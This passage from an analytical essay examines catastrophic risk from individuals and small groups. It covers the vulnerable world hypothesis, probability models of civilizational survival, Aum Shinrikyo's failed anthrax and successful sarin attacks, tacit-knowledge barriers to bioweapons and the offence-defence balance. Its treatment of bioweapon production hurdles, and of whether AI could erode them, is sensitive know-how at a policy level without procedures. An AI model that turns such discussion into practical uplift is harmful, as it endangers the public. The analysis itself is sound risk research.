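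Automation replaces workers for large actors as well as small ones. A ruler who has machines to watch the population and fly drones needs fewer officials and soldiers, some of whom might have disobeyed. The number of people needed for a worldwide effect could therefore fall a long way even if hobbyists never become dangerous.

### Knowledge as a weapon

The best-known warning about small actors is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the twentieth century, Joy wrote, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large-scale work. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities. He also expected the products of these technologies to be able to copy themselves, whereas a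 bomb goes off only once. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote of the new technologies, and he called the result *knowledge-enabled mass destruction*.

Joy had in mind people like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who killed three people in a 17-year campaign of letter bombs and other devices. Kaczynski also gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist.

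ILOVEYOU appeared a month after the essay and fits Joy's account of computers, in which replication in a network is at worst a nuisance that disables machines. He feared similar replication in the physical world. He described abuses of his three technologies as already coming within reach of individuals and small groups, but more than a quarter of a century later, no such person or group has used them to cause mass destruction, so he was early at best. He also did not address the work of making the first copy, which may be the difficult part.

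In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Wittes and Blum ask how anyone can govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere", through computer networks, biotechnology, robots or a mix of these. They call these many-to-many threats. Enlightenment political theorists justified the state as a bargain in which people give up some liberty to a power that can protect them. Wittes and Blum suggest that this bargain may be failing if the state can no longer protect them. They also think that borders no longer mark the limits of a state's vulnerability or authority.

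Their slogan combines range with access. It means that many people can each strike any target they choose, not that one person can strike everybody. American University's *The Future of Violence book review* recounts their case of OxOmar, a hacker who claimed to be Saudi and attacked thousands of Israelis online. He pledged to destroy Israel but came nowhere near doing so. Israel's police had no easy way to arrest him, and it wasn't clear whether he was a criminal, a terrorist or a soldier. A world full of such people would be miserable to police, but that alone would not bring it close to a worldwide catastrophe.

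In a critical review also titled *The Future of Violence*, a reviewer replied that most people are nice and will do nice things with technology, so a greater capacity for evil need not lead to more evil. This reply has some force against Wittes and Blum, because they describe a general condition of society, but less against Joy, whose argument requires only one Kaczynski with the right training.

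### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls the extreme case a *recipe for ruin*, meaning a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. An easy way to make huge antimatter bombs would qualify. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today, and familiar dangers each meet only part of the definition. One person released the ILOVEYOU computer worm, which spread around the world but did no catastrophic damage to humanity. Anders Behring Breivik, acting alone, murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, but the killing was confined to two places. A hydrogen bomb could kill millions, but it is neither simple nor cheap.

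Nielsen's model has two curves that rise over time as people understand the world better. One shows how much good an ordinary person can do with available technology, and the other shows how much harm. A horizontal line marks the level at which harm becomes catastrophic for humanity, and the first recipe for ruin arrives when the harm curve crosses it. Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) to bend the harm curve sharply upward, so that it crosses the line sooner. He writes that he would probably leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

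A curve can keep rising and still level off below the line, so expecting a crossing requires a separate reason. Nielsen's reason is that nature has surprised people before. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each light enough for one person to carry. Anyone who knew no nuclear physics would have found it absurd that this could destroy a city. Nielsen admits that intuitions differ here, and suspects that economists have less sense than physicists and chemists of how much is hidden in matter. But his example also counts against him, because the scarcity of bomb material has kept ordinary people from using that discovery.

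Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a working shield already exists. Nielsen therefore singles out *dominant* recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. An easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he considers it implausible. The only protection against a dominant recipe might be never to develop the science that leads to it.

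Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, doubts that ordinary government could cope. Societies usually notice a harm and then correct it, and they respond more strongly to worse threats, as they did with the damage to the ozone layer. But that response took years, and it helped that only a few companies made most of the CFCs. If individuals could make something equally dangerous at home, and faster, there might be nobody to negotiate with and no time to negotiate.

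Nielsen also has doubts about his own curve. Over the past four centuries, science and technology have increased individual power more than ever before, yet people have become much less likely to die by violence. Perhaps norms, institutions and empathy improved so much that an individual's *effective* ability to do harm hardly changed. He regards this as one of the glories of civilization, but thinks that keeping it up in a world with superintelligence would take enormous ingenuity. His caution seems right, because falling murder rates are evidence about ordinary violence and would be the same even if a recipe for ruin were one discovery away.

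### How long small groups have to wait

Even if small groups eventually obtain every capability, defenders can do a lot while they wait. Clancy has put this into a simple model. New technologies are expensive and unreliable at first, so governments and big companies get them before anyone else. Since most people do not want to hurt others, groups that do tend to be small. Clancy therefore gives the defensive uses of technology to large organizations and the offensive uses to small ones, which obtain each capability T years later:

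A(t) = A₀(1 + g)^t

a(t) = A₀(1 + g)^(t − T)

Here A(t) is the number of capabilities that large organizations have in year t, a(t) is the number that small ones have, and g is the yearly rate of growth. If a share s of all capabilities helps defenders and a share o helps attackers, then:

defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = s·A(t) ÷ o·a(t) = (s/o)(1 + g)^T

Suppose that s and o are equal, capabilities grow by 2 per cent a year and small groups wait 20 years. Defenders then have about 1.49 capabilities for each one the attackers have. At 4 per cent growth the ratio rises to 2.19, so faster science favours the defence, which Clancy finds somewhat surprising. If the wait, T, drops to 10 years, the ratio at 2 per cent growth falls to 1.22, and growth would have to double to restore it.

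AI might shorten the wait for some capabilities and not others. Clancy represents this by letting small organizations have, at once, a fraction x of what they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes:

(s/o) ÷ [(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x]

(The published version has a 1 in place of the last x, which appears to be a misprint, because it does not follow from the line before.) With s equal to o and a wait of 20 years, the results are:

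| Fraction x available at once | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Faster science still helps as long as x is below 1, but now only up to a limit. If small groups get half of the new capabilities immediately, the ratio can never rise above 2, however fast science advances. For AI itself, the wait is already short. The best open models are only some months behind those of the leading companies, and users can run them without the companies' safeguards. Schneier goes too far in writing that smaller, open models are just as good.

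The lag gives defenders warning. They can study a dangerous capability while only a few large organizations have it, and they can openly recruit, raise money and ask for criticism, which attackers can't. Clancy gives Covid-19 as an example. Roughly one in 20 to 25 scientific papers published in 2020 related to the disease, and companies with thousands of employees produced the new mRNA vaccines. A few individuals and small groups also tried to design vaccines, but they included experts, used older techniques or got weaker results.

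The model is probably too favourable to the defence. It weights all capabilities equally, but one recipe for ruin with no remedy would outweigh any number of useful defences. The lag delays small groups' access to offensive capabilities without slowing the growth of their stock, which grows at the same rate g whether they wait 5 years or 50. Faster science also gives defenders more dangers to prepare for in the same T years. Clancy's simplification also leaves out large attackers, although the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme.

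### Skills that don't travel

That programme also provides the best evidence against Joy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, has interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from both the Soviet and the American programmes, and concludes that written knowledge is not nearly enough to make such weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The staff received samples and extensive protocols but could not make the weapon, so a team from the institute had to come and work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took three more years, for a total of five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

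The missing ingredient is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people acquire by doing something and can't fully put into words. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives the example of biologists who can tell by looking that their cells are healthy but can't explain how. Leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that learning it had taken them about two decades. Experience with one disease also helps little with the next, so groups that fail with one and switch to another have to start again.

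Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of this knowledge is *communal*, meaning that a team develops it together, no member fully has it, and it tends to vanish when the team breaks up. An organization's habits and the way it divides up work also carry knowledge. If this is right, the number of people needed for a biological weapon can't simply fall to one, because only a group can hold part of the required knowledge. A secret group is also a poor place to develop it, since the precautions that keep members from being caught also keep them from learning from one another.

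She also objects that most warnings consider only the design of an agent and ignore later steps such as production, stabilization, testing and dissemination. A former Soviet weapons scientist assured her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. She asked him to go through the process step by step, and at each step he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did much the same.

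Her evidence is strong for the kind of weapon those programmes were building, but weaker for other kinds. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so an attacker would have to produce and spread all of it. With a contagious disease, an attacker could skip some of the later stages but would still have to make the first sample.

The usual reply is that machines may take over both the skill and the organization. A laboratory robot that carries out a procedure correctly contains its designers' know-how, much as an attack program contains that of the hacker who wrote it. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI could erode the tacit knowledge barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardized. Clancy also expects some barriers to fall substantially, but leaves open how far anyone can get without knowledge that never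 appears in the text used to train language models.

Ouagrham-Gormley answers that AI instructions are still only instructions, and that a novice cannot tell when they contain a critical error. She also holds, according to George Mason University (2024), that new tools bring new problems, which take new expertise to solve. This second answer describes young technologies better than mature ones. Early computers needed specialists to keep them running, but few people who use a phone today could explain how it works, and the script kiddies did not need to understand the scripts they ran.

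Biology does differ from software in a way that favours her. A program runs in much the same way on millions of machines, but water, reagents and equipment vary between laboratories, and small differences can spoil an experiment. To replace hands-on skill completely, automation would have to make laboratories alike. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the important question is what a person can do at the bench, rather than how an AI system scores on a computer test. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving novices AI help with laboratory work. If standardized, automated laboratories become common, the first ones will probably belong to companies that rent them out. A lone customer would then need neither the skill nor the team, but the company would still have to accept the order.

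## How many capable people are too many

If the power to cause a worldwide catastrophe spreads to small groups, the danger will depend on how many people have it and how likely each is to use it. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody has been particularly careful about what to invent.

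### If nuclear weapons had been easy

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to make, but in his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

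Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret further. If he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, students expelled from the field would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. The government might then try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, the survivors live without electricity or glass, and the police execute people on the spot for possessing either. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can put a bomb together. Even then, the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and generate a current.

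The story is persuasive about how hard such a secret would be to keep, but it is not evidence that nature contains one. One might object that if mass destruction were that easy, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers this objection weak because only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, whereas people who understand matter can search for the dangerous ones.

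Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, and anyone who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants could not learn of this danger from their long and peaceful history, and it would grow as they understood more chemistry.

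### The hypothesis and its four types

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is the world as it is now, with three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
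2. There is a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve worldwide coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors largely pursue their own interest, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The "unless" means that the hypothesis doesn't treat disaster as inevitable, and Bostrom's remedies mostly address the first two features. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Many positions lie between the two.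 For most of his life, Nielsen implicitly assumed a friendly world, and with it the principle that science should advance as fast as possible, with restrictions only on plainly harmful uses. He now doubts that this principle will always hold.

Easy nukes are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors could devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. His example is a "safe first strike". If missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each superpower could have hoped to escape retaliation by attacking first, and would have feared that the other might do the same.

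In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

Type 0 covers pure bad luck, where a technology has a hidden flaw and well-meaning people would go ahead with it even if they were properly coordinated. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo underestimated its yield because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute. Twelve years earlier, Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might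 ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

Rare motives are enough to cause disaster only in Type 1. If a million people could each end civilization and one in a million of them would do it, that one person would be enough. But a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming if only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would ever do it. Cars would not warm the climate if only one car owner in a million drove.

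### Ease against destructiveness

A technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability without being both extremely easy and extremely destructive. Bostrom compares two cases that require the same effort. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not quite amount to a vulnerability, because the great majority of cities might escape destruction. With "moderately easy bio-doom", the group instead makes a biological agent that can kill billions with a single release. Civilization would then probably be destroyed within a few years.

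Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, or a deep and lasting fall in world GDP. One successful bio-doom attack would be enough to reach it, whereas nuclear bombs that each killed 100,000 people would reach 1.2 billion deaths only after 12,000 successful attacks. Bostrom thinks that really easy nuclear weapons would be devastating because hundreds of people might each destroy a city without cooperating or even sharing a motive. The bombers might reach the economic threshold much sooner than the death toll, as people abandoned the cities.

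The probability of at least one success takes three numbers. Let N be the number of actors capable of causing the catastrophe, q the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, and T the number of years. One actor gets through a year without causing it with probability 1 − q. If the actors are independent and q never changes, all N of them get through T years with probability (1 − q)^(NT), so

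chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − q)^(NT) ≈ 1 − e^(−qNT)

With q at one in a million and T at 100 years, the results are:

| Capable actors, N | qNT | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The risk rises almost in proportion to N at first, then flattens near certainty. Ten thousand people would be a small technical profession. A rate of one in a million a year amounts to about one capable person in 25,000 over a 40-year career. For comparison, murderers kill more than 50 people per million each year worldwide, though hardly any of them would want to kill everyone.

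Rearranging the formula gives a limit on the number of capable actors, N. To keep the risk over T years at or below r, N must stay below about −ln(1 − r)/(qT). For a 1 per cent risk over a century, the limit is 100 actors if q is one in a million, and 100,000 if q is one in a billion. The limit is vastly higher for the moderately easy bombs. At one in a million a year, it would take 120 million capable teams to produce 12,000 attacks in a century.

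### How long civilizations last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula, with E for N and P for q. Sotos wanted to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. Astronomers need this figure for the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy might be sending out signals. In the simplest version of his model, E and P stay constant, every actor is independent, and the first to trigger the technology ends civilization.

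Half of all such civilizations will then have ended after about 0.7/(qN) years, and the mean lifetime is always below 1/(qN) years. The chance that a civilization has ended reaches 1 per cent after about one-seventieth of this median time, and 5 per cent after about one-thirteenth. Sotos sets N at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median survival to be 1,000 years, each leader must have less than a 0.035 per cent chance per year of ending civilization.

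For biotechnology, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers published from 2008 to 2015 under the heading "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, news and similar items, 585,004 papers remained. They carried 1,555,661 distinct author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He takes these 180,000 as a rough guide to how many people could exploit some future genetic technique for ending civilization. He concedes that far fewer of them engineer organisms today. Soviet weapons makers also struggled to pass on their tacit knowledge, which suggests that most of the 180,000 could not make a weapon from a published description. The figure is therefore a possible but generous future value of N.

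The results depend heavily on q, which nobody has measured. With 180,000 capable people and a q of one in ten million, the median survival time is 39 years. If q is one in a billion, it is nearly 3,900 years. Sotos considers one in a billion optimistic. He imagines a future in which 200,000 hospitals employ a million people who routinely write custom viruses to treat patients. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent for even ten years would require each of them to have a q of less than one in a billion, and he suspects human nature may rule that out.

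Sotos also lets N, the number of capable people, grow. If it rises by 1 per cent a year, median survival falls from 600 years to just under 200. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Humanity lasted 8,000 years on average in this model, but Cooper counted it as surviving until the population fell below 4,000. Taken literally, his figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so only a small remnant would be alive for most of the 8,000 years.

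In the paper's boldest claim, Sotos proposes that the formula could explain why we have found no other civilizations. The visible universe has some 10^24 stars, and only one is known to have intelligent life near it. After 80 median lifetimes, the formula leaves about one civilization in 10^24. With a million capable actors and a q of one in a billion, this takes only 56,000 years. However, the explanation works only if practically no civilization ever finds a way to bring qN close to zero. If one in a thousand did, about one in a thousand would survive.

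### Independence and a constant q

Sotos answers the objection that somebody would eventually invent a defence. He argues that a defence against one attack leaves others open, and if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. A defence must also reach people in time. But his model leaves out near misses. An attack that killed ten million people would probably change what governments allow and what laboratories sell, so q and N would be different the year after.

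Independence fails in several ways. People who want to cause a catastrophe look for one another, and leaders persuade followers to join, so willing teams form more often than they would by chance. If one person in a thousand were willing, only one randomly chosen team of five in 10^15 would consist entirely of willing people. Attacks also inspire imitators. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easy nuclear weapon, everyone would think of it as an option. Imitation matters for bombs, since it takes many of them to devastate civilization, but hardly at all for bio-doom, where the first attack is enough. When attacks cluster, there are also more long periods without any for the same average number of attacks, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one.

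Uncertainty about q makes a bigger difference than any of these. Suppose 100,000 people are capable, and q is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is 99.995 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second, so overall it is about 50 per cent. Putting the average q into the formula wrongly gives 99.3 per cent. Sotos writes that letting q vary around its mean can only shorten a civilization's life. This is true when q varies between people in the same world, because one person who is certain to act is enough, but not when we are unsure what the average q in our world is. "Almost certain" in the table is therefore conditional on q being one in a million, and someone who doesn't know q isn't justified in being that confident.

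### Aum Shinrikyo

A large N does little harm if the people who want mass death can't cause it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues this in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), written with the astronomer Martin Rees. He says that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that far fewer of them have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline" to create a dangerous germ. In the formula, q is the chance that a person tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works, and people who picture a clever villain tend to forget the second factor.

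The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main evidence on that factor. It had money, thousands of followers, trained scientists and a leader who predicted doomsday, which some members hoped to hasten. In the early 1990s, OODA Loop recounts, the cult brewed anthrax and released it from an office building and from trucks upwind of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo. The wet mixture kept clogging the sprayers, and the cult did not know that its strains were harmless. Its scientists then turned to the nerve agent sarin, which members released in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

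The most detailed study of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and several colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study. According to NTI, a non-profit security organization, his team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. The team concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that a trained person can make a chemical agent by following the recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

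This fits the evidence from the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, and it is reassuring about how far the harm could have spread as well as about the cult's limited skill. Sarin does not copy itself, and anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so even if the cult had succeeded with both, the deaths would have been confined to the places it attacked. Only contagious weapons could have served its purpose, and they would have required the skills it lacked.

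Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the Aum Shinrikyo cult. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, a group that keeps trying has a better than even chance of succeeding by its fourteenth attempt. Police can stop a group before then, but they raided Aum only after its attack on the Tokyo underground.

Such groups seem to be very rare. Bleek counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread aerosolized biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American media and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had worked on anthrax for years. If the FBI was right, the scientist had the skill that Aum lacked but apparently did not share its wish to kill millions.

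*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack followed, which counts against those forecasts but puts only a loose limit on the risk. Thirty-one years without such an attack, from 1995 to 2026, are statistically compatible with a yearly chance of almost 10 per cent.

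Only the product qN matters, so one can also estimate it from past attempts without counting capable people. There have been two known attempts since 1990, or about one every 18 years. If attempts continued at that rate and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the risk over a century would be about 5 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the risk would be about 43 per cent. Neither known attempt came near to causing a worldwide catastrophe, so even 1 per cent is too high for the past. How far the chance per attempt will rise depends on whether skill becomes easier to buy or borrow.

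### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees had been writing about these dangers since 2002. On the website Long Bets, he wagered that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By *bioerror* he meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, but he fervently hoped to lose the bet. Pinker took it in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. He argued that an extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen, and that people take pessimists more seriously than they deserve.

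Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet between Rees and Pinker excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that he and Rees eventually borrowed a rule and a deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus to settle their bet. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes there was a leak, complained that most of these agencies would never take a position. The deadline passed without two such statements, and Pinker won.

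He won under the rule and claims no more than that. Shortly before the deadline, he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak. Weeks after the deadline, the CIA, which was not on the list, also leaned towards a laboratory, with "low confidence" and no new intelligence (Fortune, 2025).

Even a clear result would have settled little. Someone might have started out thinking two theories equally likely, one giving the disaster a 50 per cent chance of happening by the deadline and the other 5 per cent. After seeing no disaster, they should still think the first theory has about a 34 per cent chance of being right.

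The possibility of an accident weakens Pinker's argument more than the bet did. Incompetence protects the world from malicious people, but the people who could accidentally let a dangerous virus escape are those with the skill to handle one. Sotos includes accidents in q, and notes that an organism preserved in a laboratory has already caused a pandemic, the influenza of 1977. Rees and Pinker write that many hundreds of laboratories study and modify dangerous pathogens. If there are 500, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of starting a catastrophic pandemic by mistake, the chance of at least one in a century is about 39 per cent.

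## The offence-defence balance: when wide reach favours the attacker

Whether an attack or accident becomes a catastrophe depends partly on what people have done to stop it. The fifth premise of the modern argument, that defence and coordination do not keep pace, is partly a claim about the *offence-defence balance*. This is how much money and effort it takes to cause harm with a set of technologies, compared with how much it takes to prevent or limit that harm. Scholars developed the idea to explain wars between states, and it needs some adjustment to fit a lone attacker or a virus.

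### Measuring the balance

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that the offence has the advantage when "it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. He expected this advantage to make war more likely, because every state would have more to fear from its neighbours.

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, quotes this definition and warns that people often confuse the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. Germany's tank tactics made it stronger than its neighbours early in the Second World War, when few military leaders elsewhere had worked out how best to use tanks. People take its victories in that period as proof that tanks make attack easier than defence for everyone. But in the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact understood tanks well, the usual view was that the defender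 would have the advantage.

Later scholars expressed "easier" as a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In an example by Sean Lynn-Jones, a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, so the balance is 3:1 in the neighbour's favour.

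Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who said that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that the balance couldn't be measured. The complaint about measurement is hard to dismiss, because most weapons serve both attack and defence, and their effect depends on terrain, numbers and skill. Even professionals misjudge the balance. Before 1914, Europe's generals failed to foresee what machine guns and barbed wire would do to an advancing army. Fearon suggests judging the balance by how wars between roughly equal opponents unfold. Defence dominates if they wear each other down for years, and offence dominates if a few battles decide the war. This method works for past wars, but it can't be used to predict how a new kind of attack would go.

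There may be no single offence-defence balance to measure. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes an invented country that would have to spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to seize half the neighbour's land, but might need to spend no more than the neighbour to seize all of it, because the defenders are too few to hold everything. A claim such as "biology favours the attacker" is therefore incomplete without the attacker and their aim. A contagious virus is nearly useless to a general who wants to occupy a city, but it might suit a cult that wants to kill everyone.

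### Four combinations

A technology with a long reach need not favour the attacker, and one that favours the attacker need not have a long reach.

| | Attacker has the advantage | Defender has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Short reach** | A bomb in a parked car | A machine gun in a trench |
| **Long reach** | A new, deadly and very contagious virus for which nobody has a vaccine | A computer worm that exploits a flaw most owners have already patched |

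A car bomb costs little, and no government can search every parked car. But the explosion harms one street, so a country can survive many such attacks. A computer worm can reach any computer on the internet but can infect few of them.

The advantage can also shift between attacker and defender. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since 1796. Defenders gained the advantage once health workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a worldwide campaign to deliver it, even though the virus remained as contagious as before. The last natural case occurred in 1977. If someone released the virus today, when few people under 50 have had the vaccine, the attacker would again have an advantage, at least until health workers could distribute stockpiled vaccine.

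Nuclear missiles are hard to place in the table. Hardly anything can stop them in flight, so an attacker who only wants to destroy has the advantage. Yet Fearon counts nuclear weapons as favouring the defence, because a state that can retaliate after any attack is very hard to conquer. The threat of retaliation deters only attackers who can be located and have something to lose, so it gives little protection against small groups and none against accidents.

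### What a longer reach does to defenders

In October 1984 an IRA bomb in a Brighton hotel killed five people but missed the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The IRA said in a statement that it would "only have to be lucky once", whereas the government would have to be lucky always. Many kinds of attacker have this advantage, but how much it matters depends on how far the effects of an attack can reach.

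Suppose that an attacker tries once in each of 200 countries, and that each country stops 99 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. If the effects are local, the attacker harms two countries on average. If they are worldwide, there is about an 87 per cent chance that all 200 are harmed, including those whose own defences worked. When effects are worldwide, an attacker who knows which country has the weakest defences also doesn't need to try the others.

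Defenders can tolerate a poor cost ratio against small groups, because small groups have small budgets. The number of kinds of attack that need separate defences can matter more. If defending against an attack costs 1,000 times as much as the attack itself, a group with $1 million forces everyone else to spend $1 billion, or about 0.001 per cent of what the world produces in a year. But if the group could choose among 10,000 kinds of attack and each required its own defence, the total would be $10 trillion, or about 9 per cent.

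Fast spread also makes defence harder. If the number of infected people or machines doubles every *d* days and defenders take *t* days to respond, the number grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the response begins. With a 30-day response and a doubling time of five days, the outbreak grows to 64 times its original size. With a doubling time of three days it grows to 1,024 times, and with one day to about a billion times, unless it runs out of hosts first.

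Recovery also gets harder when a disaster affects every region. Boston could send Halifax a relief train because the explosion had not touched Boston. In the spring of 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies because they needed them at home. Insurance also works less well when everyone suffers losses at once, since it relies on premiums from unaffected people to cover the losses of others.

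A weapon's long reach sometimes protects people by deterring the attacker. The Course Correct describes a hypothetical poor country that secretly stockpiles contagious biological weapons but never uses them, for fear that the disease will come back across the border. Its neighbour then builds impenetrable walls against a conventional invasion. The walls would also keep the disease on the neighbour's side, so the poor country has less reason to hold back. This fear of infection might restrain a government, but it would not restrain a group that wanted to kill everyone, or prevent an accident.

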